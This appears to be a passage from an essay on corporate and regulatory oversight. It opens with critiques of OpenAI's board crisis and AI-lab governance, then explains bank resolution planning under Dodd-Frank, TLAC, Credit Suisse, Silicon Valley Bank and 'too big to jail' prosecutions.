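Fried and Reiter use the two cases to argue that overseers whom investors cannot remove may be "worse than useless". The mission to "benefit humanity" is too open-ended for anyone to write a contract that rewards an overseer for achieving it. If investors also cannot dismiss the overseer, it has no financial reason to avoid harming them or to pursue the mission competently. It may therefore harm both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". The crisis at Ben & Jerry's left its directors with permanent sales in Israel. At OpenAI, Altman stayed while most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the researchers most concerned with safety, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to investors,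 and they see the risk of double trouble as a likely reason for Anthropic's investor override.

This shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with overseers of this kind, and one of the two failures followed twenty years without an open break. Successful vetoes may also attract less attention. If the dispute over the Vermont factory had been the only one, few people outside the company would have heard of its board. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

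Fried and Reiter acknowledge that people still disagree about the directors' motives. They say that OpenAI's board apparently acted at least partly for safety reasons, but that it may simply have disliked Altman. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". In March 2024 OpenAI reported that WilmerHale, the law firm its new board had hired, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. Trust and safety are hard to separate, because an overseer that cannot trust what the chief executive reports has no good way of estimating the danger. McCauley testified to "real doubts" on that point. Still, if the dismissal was mainly about management, it is weaker evidence about how overseers behave when they believe a particular model is dangerous.

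The larger gap is that nobody knows what would have happened if the board had held firm. Most of the staff might have gone to Microsoft, or a few dozen might have left and the rest settled down under Shear. Fried and Reiter suggest that OpenAI may have become less safe, and Campbell's testimony gives this some support. She said that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and that OpenAI dissolved both of its long-term safety teams in 2024. But comparing OpenAI before and after the crisis cannot separate the effect of dismissing Altman from the effect of bringing him back. The company might also have moved in the same direction even if the board had never acted. Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving, a "big new vision" that suited a new company.

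The usual criticism, that such overseers give in to pressure and do too little, also fits OpenAI's case. An article in the *Harvard Law Review* uses the term "superstakeholders" for investors, Microsoft and employees who held shares. They all opposed the board in 2023, and the board gave in. If the directors had never moved against Altman, the critics could have cited that too, so their prediction is hard to disprove. But the criticism explains the board's reversal better than Fried and Reiter's theory, which mainly explains why directors with no money at stake were willing to risk the company.

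The two criticisms imply opposite remedies. If overseers do too much, investors should be able to remove them, and if they do too little, they need more protection from investors. Neither remedy would have given OpenAI's directors a better investigation, a committed successor or a statement that the staff believed. Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two labs have such overseers, competitors can take up whatever profitable work the overseers refuse, so the public gains little from the refusal. This applies however well an overseer prepares.

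## How regulators prepare a large bank for failure

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, with about $640 billion of assets and no plan for its own failure. Its London arm depended on cash from New York to make its daily payments, so it entered insolvency proceedings the same day, and many of its clients waited years to recover their own securities. Dozens of other Lehman companies went before courts in other countries. Lehman had some 900,000 derivatives contracts, whose value depends on things like interest rates or share prices, and the firms on the other side ended most of them within two months. On September 16, a money market fund that had lent to Lehman told investors they would not get all their money back, and the US government rescued the insurer AIG.

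Ordinary bankruptcy suits a company whose creditors can wait. A court freezes their claims while managers and lenders negotiate, and an airline, for example, can usually keep selling tickets. But a large bank borrows much of its money for days or weeks at a time, and few lenders will renew a loan to a bankrupt bank. American bankruptcy law also exempts most derivatives from the freeze. And the judge has to be fair to the company's creditors, which may not protect everyone else.

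The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures Americans' bank deposits, had for decades taken over failing banks itself instead of leaving them to the bankruptcy courts. But it could not take over the companies that owned those banks, or their other subsidiaries, until Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. Title I of the Act requires the largest financial companies to plan how they could go through bankruptcy without wider damage. Title II lets the FDIC take over a company if bankruptcy would still seriously threaten the country's financial stability. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains how the agency would use this power, which it had not yet used at the time.

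### A plan for failing

Section 165(d) of the Act requires banking groups with at least $250 billion of assets, and other financial companies that the government has singled out as risky, to write a resolution plan, or living will. The requirement is in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, and the detailed rules are in *Resolution Plans* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. The eight most important American banks file a plan every two years and the others every three. A bank's directors must approve the plan before it goes to the FDIC and the Federal Reserve.

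The plan has to describe each step, how long it would take, and what might go wrong. It must allow for the bank failing during a severe recession. It may not rely on extraordinary government support, so the bank can't resolve every difficulty in the plan by assuming a rescue.

The plan doesn't bind a bankruptcy court or the FDIC, and nobody can sue over it. It is useful mainly because a bank has to make changes to write a plausible one. Large banks used to arrange their subsidiaries mostly to suit tax and compliance. According to the FDIC, they have since reduced the number of legal entities, simplified their ownership structures, and identified businesses they could sell. The FDIC also learns how the bank works internally, which it would otherwise have to find out during the crisis.

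Each bank must list its critical functions, which the American rules call critical operations. These are activities whose sudden end would threaten the financial stability of the United States. The rules separate them from "core business lines", whose failure would cost the bank a lot of revenue, profit or value. A credit card business might earn much of a bank's profit, but it would not be a critical function, because customers could get cards elsewhere. Settling trades for other banks would be a critical function if hardly any other firm could do it, even if it earned far less. The bank's managers would probably still fight harder to keep the credit card business.

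To draw up the list, a bank examines the markets it works in, how much each matters to the financial system, and how large a part it plays in each. Regulators review the list at least every six years and can add functions, which the bank cannot remove by itself. To drop a function that only the bank had listed, it must explain why and usually keep planning for that function for another year.

### Deciding that the bank has failed

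Under Title II, a company must be "in default or in danger of default" before the FDIC can take it over. A company meets this test if it has filed for bankruptcy or soon will, if losses are likely to use up nearly all its capital with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this, if its assets are likely to be worth less than it owes, or if it probably cannot pay its debts as they fall due. Because the test includes likely events, officials can act while the company still has some money.

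Three authorities must normally agree to the takeover, an arrangement known as the "three keys". Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must recommend it. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that the company meets the test, that no private buyer or investor can prevent the default, and that bankruptcy would seriously affect financial stability, among other things. If the group's main business is securities trading or insurance, a different agency makes the recommendation in place of the FDIC.

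If the company's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision. It may consider only whether the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the company was a financial company and that it was failing. The owners therefore can't wear the government down with a long lawsuit. But any of the three authorities can stop the takeover, so a single nervous official may be enough to delay it.

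Timing is difficult even if everyone is willing to act. Closing the bank early ends its chance of recovery, and waiting uses up the money that an orderly resolution needs. To make delay harder, the largest banks have set trigger levels for capital and cash at which their directors must consider filing for bankruptcy. The FDIC would prefer to take over on a Friday after American markets close, so that it has the weekend to organize the bank before most markets reopen.

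### Making shareholders and lenders bear the loss

A large American bank is usually a group of companies. A holding company at the top sells shares and bonds to investors and owns the others. One of those takes deposits, another trades securities, and others may run computer systems or employ staff. The FDIC's preferred method, single point of entry, puts only the holding company into resolution, while the companies that deal with customers stay open.

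The FDIC takes over the powers of the holding company's shareholders, directors and officers. It then creates a bridge financial company and transfers to it nearly everything the holding company owned, including the operating companies. The FDIC can do this without consent from customers, other regulators or a court. The shares and most of the unsecured debt stay with the old company, and their holders wait to see what the group is worth.

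In a hypothetical example, a bank has assets of 1,000, funded by 820 from depositors and other everyday creditors, 100 from investors in loss-absorbing debt, and 80 from shareholders. It then loses 120 on bad loans.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 880 | 880 |
| Operating liabilities (deposits and similar) | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Loss-absorbing debt | 100 | 100 | 0 |
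| Shareholders' capital | 80 | −40 | 60 |

After the loss, the bank owes 920 and has only 880 in assets, so it is insolvent. The first 80 of the loss wipes out the shareholders. The other 40 falls on the holders of the loss-absorbing debt, whose claim of 100 is now worth 60. The FDIC converts that 60 into new share capital, which makes the former lenders the bank's owners. The depositors lose nothing, because the bank has 880 to cover the 820 it owes them. Its new capital equals about 6.8 percent of its assets.

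The loss has to pass from the operating bank to the holding company. Suppose the holding company had put 80 into the operating bank as shares and lent it the other 100. After losing 120, the operating bank has a capital shortfall of 40. Forgiving the holding company's loan of 100 then gives the operating bank 60 of capital, so it doesn't have to default on anyone outside the group. The bridge company owns a solvent bank worth 60, and the outside investors who lent the old holding company 100 will eventually share that value.

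The bank could lose up to 180 before its depositors were exposed. But after a loss of 170, the new bank would have only 10 of capital to support assets of 830. Another loss of 1.3 percent of its assets would sink it, so few people would trust it with their money. The debt therefore has to cover the loss and leave enough to give the bank capital that regulators and lenders will accept on Monday morning.

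This distinction also explains why ordinary capital rules are not enough. They are meant to keep a bank from failing, and a failing bank may already have lost most of the capital they required. The American rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity, Long-Term Debt, and Clean Holding Company Requirements* (2017), adds a requirement meant to reduce the damage if the bank fails anyway.

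The debt must also stay in place while the bank deteriorates. Depositors can withdraw their money as soon as they hear a bad rumor, but the holder of a ten-year bond can only sell it to someone else, which takes no cash out of the bank. The American rule stops the largest banks' holding companies from borrowing short-term from outsiders or entering into many kinds of derivatives, and it limits most of their other debts to 5 percent of their loss-absorbing capacity. Regulators also limit how much of this debt other large banks can hold, because otherwise one bank's failure might spread to others. The debt may also reduce moral hazard, because its holders cannot count on a rescue.

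### The international standards

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies. It cannot make law, but its members agree to implement its standards. Its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024) lists twelve features that every country's resolution system should have. The FSB adopted the list in 2011 and revised it in 2014, and the 2024 version changed only an annex on payment and clearing systems. In January 2026 the FSB still described the list as the global standard, although it was planning a wider review of how authorities prepare for crises.

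For about thirty of the world's most important banks, the FSB also sets a minimum for total loss-absorbing capacity, which counts shareholders' capital and suitable debt together. Under the FSB's *Total Loss-absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2015), an investment qualifies in principle only if it is stable and long-term and the investor cannot demand repayment at short notice. The minimum was 16 percent of risk-weighted assets from January 2019 and rose to 18 percent in January 2022, as the FSB (2015) had announced. AFME, a European banking industry body, gives the accompanying minimum as 6.75 percent of leverage exposure in its briefing *Total Loss Absorbing Capacity (TLAC)*. Banks based in emerging markets have until January 2028 to reach both figures. The FSB's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC)* page still presents the 2015 terms as the standard.

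Risk-weighted assets give safe assets, such as government bonds, less weight than risky loans. Leverage exposure counts roughly all assets in full, plus some commitments off the balance sheet. A bank must meet both minimums. If all the invented bank's assets carried full risk weight, its 180 would be exactly 18 percent of risk-weighted assets. If they carried half weight on average, it would need 90 under the first test and about 67.5 under the second. The leverage test is stricter only if risk-weighted assets fall below 37.5 percent of leverage exposure, so it mainly guards against a bank whose assets look safer than they are. Banks must also hold their usual capital buffers on top of the risk-weighted minimum.

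These amounts may still be too small. Wilmarth, in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, argues that losses imposed on a holding company's shareholders and bondholders will not supply the resources a failed megabank needs, which makes another bailout possible. The example partly supports this objection, since the method works only if the loss is well below 180. The FDIC acknowledges that a bank in a worse state might need a different strategy, in which some operating companies go through their own insolvency proceedings. That would bring back some of the problems that single point of entry is meant to avoid.

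### Getting through the first weeks

New capital is of little use if everyone who deals with the bank leaves. Many derivatives contracts let one side cancel if the other side, or its parent company, becomes insolvent. If thousands of firms cancel at once, they rush to sell the bank's collateral and replace the contracts, which can push down prices and spread the losses.

Title II therefore stays these cancellations for one business day. During the stay, the FDIC can transfer the contracts, or the parent company's guarantees of them, to the bridge company or another sound firm. After a transfer, the other side cannot use the failure as grounds to cancel, but it can still cancel if the bank stops paying. One day is enough if the FDIC has already decided where the contracts will go.

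The stay did not apply in ordinary bankruptcy, and a court in London, for example, might not enforce it on a contract under English law. In 2017, regulators required the largest banks to write equivalent terms into their contracts. Most of the banks did so by signing a standard industry agreement, which saved them from renegotiating with each trading partner.

The bank also has to keep buying and sharing ordinary services. The company that runs the group's computers may be separate from the one that takes deposits, and an outside supplier may have a right to end its contract when the bank fails. The largest banks have added terms to important contracts that stop suppliers from ending them because of the resolution, and some contracts let a buyer of part of the bank take over the service. The banks have also set prices for the services their own companies provide to each other, so that a business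 can keep buying them after it is sold. American regulators recommend giving the companies that provide critical services enough money to run for six months without help from the parent. The FSB's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024) includes an added note on keeping digital services running.

Even a solvent bank can run out of cash if its lenders hesitate. If the bank's own cash and private loans fall short, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund and lend to the bridge company. At first, it can borrow up to 10 percent of the failed company's assets as reported in the latest accounts, which is 100 for the invented bank. To borrow more, or for longer than 30 days, it needs a repayment plan approved by the Treasury Secretary. The limit then rises to 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment,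 which would be 792 if all the bank's remaining assets were available. The interest rate includes a surcharge to encourage the bank to repay quickly.

Under the law, this money is a loan meant to cover a shortage of cash, not a shortage of capital. If the failed company's assets are not enough to repay it, the FDIC must charge other large financial companies for the difference. Taxpayers should lose nothing in the end, but they lend a great deal of money during the crisis, and healthy competitors may have to pay for a bank they had no part in running.

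### New managers and a way out

The old board loses its position as soon as the FDIC takes over, and the Act requires the FDIC to remove directors and officers who were responsible for the failure. The FDIC can also recover pay from senior executives who were substantially to blame. It keeps a list of vetted candidates to run a bridge company, and would choose a new chief executive and board from that list. Most other staff would stay, and the bank's plan identifies the ones it most needs to keep. The new managers would run the bank day to day, while the FDIC would decide on large sales, funding and senior appointments.

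The bridge company is temporary. Its managers work out what caused the failure and then sell, shrink or close parts of the group. They might sell a wealth management business whole, for example, and let a trading portfolio run down. A single buyer for everything would be hard to find, and selling to another giant bank might create one that is even harder to close. The FDIC therefore expects to hand the surviving business to the old company's creditors by giving them new shares and bonds in place of their claims. This requires audited accounts and an independent valuation, so it would probably take at least nine months. The law allows a bridge company two years, plus up to three one-year extensions.

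### Rejecting a plan

A bank that is too big to fail borrows more cheaply, so it has some reason to write a weak plan. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can jointly find that a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. They must tell the bank which deficiencies led to this finding. The bank normally has 90 days to send a revised plan, including any changes it will make to its business.

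If the bank misses the deadline or fails to fix the deficiencies, the two agencies can require it to hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities, until it produces an adequate plan. In December 2016, for example, the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new foreign banking entities or buying nonbank companies, and lifted the ban the following April. If a bank still has no adequate plan two years after the agencies impose such measures, they can order it to sell businesses, provided the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

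The penalties are useful because the agencies can apply them while the bank is healthy. A ban on acquisitions annoys a bank's managers and costs its shareholders money, but it is very unlikely to cause a run, so the bank cannot easily respond by threatening to collapse. In the threshold model, q is close to zero. An AI lab's overseer would have a similar advantage if it could limit the lab's growth until the lab had a workable plan for a halt.

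But the process is slow, and both agencies must agree. They have up to a year to review a plan. The 90 days for a revision and the two years under restrictions follow, so a bank with a hopeless plan might keep all its businesses for more than three years. If only one agency considers a weakness serious enough to be a deficiency, the bank gets the milder finding of a "shortcoming", which it must explain or fix by its next plan. Regulators can also express doubts without using the power. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that they did this with American Express in September 2026.

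Some regulators think judging written plans is a poor use of time. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*, reports that the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, wants fewer long narratives and faster access to the data the agency would need during a failure. According to Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks, the FDIC's proposal would end findings on whether plans are credible under its separate planning rule for insured banks, as distinct from their parent companies. The law firm Freshfields notes that the proposal does not change section 165(d) for now. Hill has a point, since a list of suppliers and passwords would help more during a failure than an essay on strategy. But without a finding that can lead to penalties, a bank has less reason to reorganize in the years before a failure.

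### What makes the closure of a bank believable

A bank's leaders can bet that officials will lose their nerve, and in 2008 they were often right. Dodd-Frank made that bet riskier, partly by specifying who has the power to act, which boards must vote, what the Treasury Secretary must find and how long a court may take. Officials therefore don't have to persuade the bank's owners or invent a legal basis overnight, and the owners cannot use the threat of a year of lawsuits to argue for waiting.

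The bank already has the money to absorb the loss, because investors bought its loss-absorbing debt years earlier. An official who first had to find 120 would be under great pressure to choose whatever option the bank's lenders would accept.

If a bank's payments service and a reckless trading business share the same staff, computers and legal entity, closing the trading business may also stop payments, and the bank's leaders can use that threat to protect the trading. Once the bank has listed its critical functions and worked out what each one needs, an official can close the trading desk and keep payments going.

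A bank's contracts also have to stay in force when it fails, or the other preparations may come undone within days. Fresh capital would not keep the bank open if its trading partners cancelled their contracts and its software supplier left. Contract terms that prevent this are also the hardest preparation to arrange late. A supplier may agree to them in an ordinary year because failure seems remote and it wants the business, but once failure is likely, it has a strong reason to keep its right to leave.

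## What happened when authorities faced firms they feared to close

No authority has yet carried out the resolution plan of one of the world's largest banks, so most of the evidence on whether these plans work is indirect. The broadest collection of this evidence, the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021), looked for signs in market prices that investors still expected rescues. If a large bank borrows more cheaply than a smaller firm with similar risks, the difference may show how much lenders are counting on a government rescue. But large banks also borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as having more varied businesses.

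The evaluation estimated this funding advantage by comparing firms' bond yields and the prices of their credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. It also compared the actual price of a bank's swaps with the price its shares implied. Rescues tend to protect lenders more than shareholders, so if the swaps cost less than the shares imply, lenders are probably expecting a rescue.

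In most of the estimates, the advantage rose sharply in the 2008 crisis, rose again during Europe's debt crisis in 2011, and fell after the reforms began in 2012. But on average it did not fall below its level before the crisis. That is disappointing after a decade of work, though the years before 2007 are a poor benchmark, because investors then gave little thought to bank failures and so placed little value on the chance of a rescue.

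Other comparisons give clearer evidence that the reforms worked. The advantage was smaller in countries that had carried out more of them. Since about 2014, insuring the debt of a bank's holding company has also cost more than insuring the debt of its operating companies. Investors would price the debt this way if they expected a single-point-of-entry resolution, in which the holding company's lenders take the losses. The evaluation does not attribute the whole decline to the reforms, because interest rates and other bank rules changed in the same years.

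All four updated studies found that the advantage grew when the pandemic began in 2020, although the increase was statistically significant in only two. Investors may believe in resolution during quiet years but expect a rescue again when trouble arrives. But governments were then supporting the whole economy, so the prices are hard to interpret.

The practical preparations were also incomplete. Nearly every country that is home to one of the largest banks had the legal power to resolve it, but it was often unclear where a failing bank would get cash, how officials would value its assets, and how authorities in different countries would work together. The average bank in this group still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions. Since 2016, authorities had resolved three banks of national importance, but they had spent public money on others, including Monte dei Paschi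 di Siena in Italy and Nord/LB in Germany.

The economist Martin Hellwig argues in *Twelve years after the financial crisis* that the remaining gaps are serious and include the politics of closing a bank. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, instead emphasizes the evaluation's conclusion that the reforms reduced systemic risk and brought society net benefits. Berndt and colleagues (2018), whom the evaluation cites, found that investors thought a rescue of the largest American banks less likely after the reforms than before the crisis. Officials from the institutions that had designed the reforms wrote the evaluation, so their admission that resolution in a systemic crisis "remains untested" deserves more weight than their praise.

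### Credit Suisse: a plan that nobody used

Two years later, the Swiss authorities had to decide whether to use such a plan. Credit Suisse was Switzerland's second-largest bank, with about CHF 530 billion in assets. After years of scandals and losses, its customers withdrew about CHF 110 billion in the last quarter of 2022. They began withdrawing money again in March 2023, when US bank failures frightened investors and Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money. On the night of March 15, the Swiss central bank offered a loan of up to CHF 50 billion, which calmed the markets for about a day.

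The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse that would have wiped out the bank's shareholders and turned more than CHF 50 billion of loss-absorbing bonds into new capital. On Sunday, March 19, the government instead announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion in UBS shares, less than half of Credit Suisse's market value on Friday. An emergency decree let the sale go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders.

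The public commitments were much larger than the price UBS paid. The central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion in further loans, half of it guaranteed by the government, and Credit Suisse's emergency borrowing reached CHF 168 billion. The government also promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on hard-to-value assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. UBS gave up the guarantees that August and taxpayers had lost nothing, though nobody could have known on the Sunday of the deal that this would happen.

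The authorities gave several reasons for rejecting the plan. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, feared that the first resolution of a global bank, while markets were already nervous, would set off an international crisis. Lawyers had not settled whether converting bonds held by American investors would break US securities law. The plan was also meant to replace lost capital, but Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and was failing because its customers no longer trusted it. UBS's name might have brought them back even if new capital did not.

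FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off its additional tier 1 bonds, or AT1s, a risky kind of debt meant to absorb losses early. They had a face value of CHF 16.5 billion, according to Borel & Barbey's *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court Has Annulled FINMA's Decision* (2025). Shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder does, but here they kept CHF 3 billion and the AT1 holders got nothing. More than 3,000 people appealed.

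In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off had no legal basis (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). It found that the bonds' conditions for a write-off had not been met, and that the relevant article of the emergency decree was unconstitutional (JURIST, *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025). The court did not decide what the bondholders should get. FINMA (2025) said that it would appeal, and defended the write-off as part of a package that needed extraordinary state support. The court then suspended the other cases until the Federal Supreme Court had decided this one (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). Resolution would also have cost these investors their money, but shareholders would have lost theirs first and the regulator would have been using ordinary law. The authorities gave up much of the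 plan's legal protection when they departed from it.

In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's directors and managers for the bank's collapse and concluded that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis. But it criticized FINMA, the financial regulator, for a 2017 concession that made the bank's capital look stronger than it was. It also faulted the government for being slow to create a public source of emergency cash, which the government had to improvise in March 2023.

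The sale left Switzerland with one giant bank and no domestic rival large enough to buy it, so the same solution will not be available again. The main reform debated in 2026 concerns how UBS funds its foreign subsidiaries. If a parent bank pays for a subsidiary partly with borrowed money and the subsidiary then loses value, the parent's capital shrinks. The parent may be unable to sell foreign businesses during a crisis without weakening itself, as happened at Credit Suisse. Swissinfo's *UBS* (2026) reports that in June Keller-Sutter still wanted UBS to cover the full value of these subsidiaries with its best-quality capital. trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026) reports that in September the upper house voted 29 to 16 for 90 percent.

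UBS's equivalent of the threat of collapse was that it might move abroad. Its choices after the September vote ranged from retaining billions in extra capital to shrinking its international business (Foy, 2026, *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*). In November a committee of the lower house backed the 90 percent rule by 13 votes to 12. UBS expects the rule to require about $16 billion of extra capital if parliament approves it (Colliander, 2026, *Bakslag för UBS*). UBS's shares fell only slightly on the day of the committee vote (*Lex UBS*, 2026). Investors don't seem to have thought the rule ruinous, although many had probably expected it since September.

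### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature: closing the bank and saving its customers

The American bank failures that had frightened investors happened even faster. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets and many technology start-ups as customers. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank that Friday morning without waiting for the weekend. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion of assets, that Sunday.

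Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and about 90% of the money in both banks was above that limit. One company, Circle, had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, which would have left the large depositors with losses. It allows an exception if those losses would seriously harm the financial system, with much the same three approvals as a Title II takeover. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary approved the exception on the Sunday evening, so every depositor got all their money. The FDIC later estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors cost about $16.3 billion, which it charged to other banks.

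Both the Swiss and the American authorities are often said to have "rescued the banks", but they protected different people.

| | Credit Suisse | Silicon Valley Bank and Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | Received no protection |
| Bondholders | AT1 holders lost everything, others nothing | Received no protection |
| Depositors | Lost nothing | Lost nothing, even above the insured limit |
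| Top managers | The chief executive joined UBS's leadership | The FDIC removed them |
| Services | Continued under UBS | Continued in temporary banks, then under buyers |

The American regulators did close the two banks, and any bank executive could see that the owners and managers were not spared. But the regulators were unwilling to impose losses on the customers. That weakens market discipline among depositors instead, because large depositors now have less reason to ask whether their bank is safe.

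Neither American bank was large enough to need a plan under section 165(d). Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan under the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks only three months before it failed. These cases are therefore weak evidence of whether regulators will follow a mature plan, but they do show what officials will protect when they have a weekend to decide.

### Prosecutors and the fear of destroying a company

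American prosecutors face a similar choice when they charge a large company, because a convicted company may lose the licenses and customers it needs. Their caution dates largely from the case of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of the energy company Enron. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes how plea negotiations broke down and the firm fought the charge both in public and in court. Hundreds of clients left before a jury convicted the firm in June. Felons could not audit public companies, so by the end of August Andersen had given up that work, which was most of its business.

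In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, but by then the firm had collapsed. *Prosecuting in the Shadows* (Baker, 2019) describes the wave of criticism that followed the loss of some 85,000 jobs. That was roughly Andersen's whole worldwide staff, many of whom moved to competitors along with their clients, so displacement was high in the terms of the threshold model. The effect of the indictment is also hard to separate from that of the Enron scandal, which was already driving clients away.

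Baker cites the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's view that this criticism helped push the Justice Department toward deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file charges but do not pursue them if the company pays a penalty and keeps certain promises. The best-known example is the 2012 settlement with HSBC, a British bank. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary, and the bank had processed about $660 million of payments that broke US sanctions. HSBC admitted this and paid about $1.92 billion, and prosecutors charged none of its employees.

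*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs the decision from Treasury emails. In September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section wanted HSBC to plead guilty. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, then warned the chair of the Federal Reserve in a letter that prosecuting such a bank could spread financial trouble. The next day, the agency that licenses national banks told other officials that a conviction would force it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. British regulators replied that even the threat of this "could result in a global financial disaster". The Justice Department asked the Treasury what the effect would be, but an official there later testified that the Treasury could offer no meaningful assessment.

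In November, Attorney General Eric Holder gave HSBC one week to accept a take-it-or-leave-it deferred prosecution agreement. The bank negotiated for another month and got better terms. Under the first draft, for example, executives whose business failed its compliance review would lose their whole bonus for the year. The final version applied only to senior executives, and losing the whole bonus was possible but no longer automatic.

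The committee's staff concluded that fear of financial disruption had decided the matter. Their report came from the administration's political opponents, the full committee never adopted it, and the Justice Department had refused to hand over records of its internal discussions. But Holder told senators in March 2013 that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute them", though he said two months later that people had misconstrued this. The fear clearly mattered, even if other considerations did too.

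Banks did later plead guilty. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping Americans evade taxes, and survived for another nine years. HuffPost (2014) reported that the US securities regulator let the bank keep its license, and that the New York Fed limited its penalty to a $100 million fine. Kwak, in *Is Credit Suisse Really in Jail?*, notes that the bank's chief executive expected business to continue as usual. Regulators had made a conviction survivable by removing most of its consequences, which also made it a weaker deterrent. Werle, in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime When Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, argues that prosecutors cannot credibly threaten such firms with the full penalties.

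### How often conviction destroys a company

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found that no publicly traded company convicted in American federal courts from 2001 to 2010 had failed because of its conviction, which weakens the case for the Justice Department's caution. An early draft of the paper counted 51 such companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Of these, 36 were still in business and listed on the same stock exchange, and 11 had merged or been bought on good terms. The other four had failed for reasons that Markoff judged unrelated to their convictions.

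This is better evidence than anyone offered in the HSBC discussions, but it has limits. The 51 companies were not a random sample, because prosecutors had been offering deferred prosecution to companies they thought a conviction would destroy. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no failures caused by conviction would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. The study also left out Andersen, which was a partnership and had no listed shares. Finally, the result depends on judging why each of the four companies failed, which is seldom obvious when a firm has several problems at once.

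Markoff accepts that some companies are at risk, and suggests asking whether a conviction threatens the core of the business. Andersen sold its signature on other companies' accounts, and a conviction made that signature worthless. A manufacturer that pleads guilty to polluting a river can usually keep selling its products. Markoff would keep deferred prosecution for firms in Andersen's position and seek convictions for most others.

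Other lawyers disagree. Golumbic and Lichy (2014), in *The “Too Big to Jail” Effect*, would keep deferred prosecution agreements and have judges review their terms. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* calls the Andersen prosecution misguided and recommends civil penalties aimed at the part of a business that misbehaved, because such penalties hurt fewer innocent people. This objection holds despite Markoff's figures, since a company can stay in business and still dismiss thousands of employees who did nothing wrong.

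### Do resolution plans get used?

One reading of the bank cases is that officials abandon their plans in a real crisis. The strongest evidence is Credit Suisse. Switzerland had spent a decade preparing to resolve a global bank, but when Credit Suisse was failing, the government preferred a sale that it had to arrange by emergency decree. The American authorities followed the law when they closed their two banks, but they used an exception to avoid imposing losses on depositors. The Italian and German cases also fit this reading. Investors who saw these cases may reasonably expect the next government to improvise too.

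The other reading is that plans give officials more choices, even if officials do not follow the plans exactly. The Financial Stability Board took this view in its review of the 2023 failures, which concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative for the Swiss. A government with a workable alternative has less need to accept a buyer's terms. According to press reports, UBS first offered CHF 1 billion and then tripled its offer, though it also obtained a very generous guarantee. Spain's Banco Popular is a clearer success. In June 2017, European authorities wiped out its shareholders and junior bondholders overnight and sold it to Santander for one euro. The bank opened as usual the next morning, and no public money was needed.

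The second reading is harder to test, because almost any outcome is compatible with authorities having had more choices. It is more useful to ask whether the preparations changed who lost money. In 2008, governments often protected shareholders and nearly all lenders. In 2023, the American banks' shareholders lost their investment, Credit Suisse's shareholders lost most of theirs, and the AT1 holders bore a large loss that would probably have fallen on taxpayers in 2008. That is a real change, even though the court later found the AT1 write-off unlawful.

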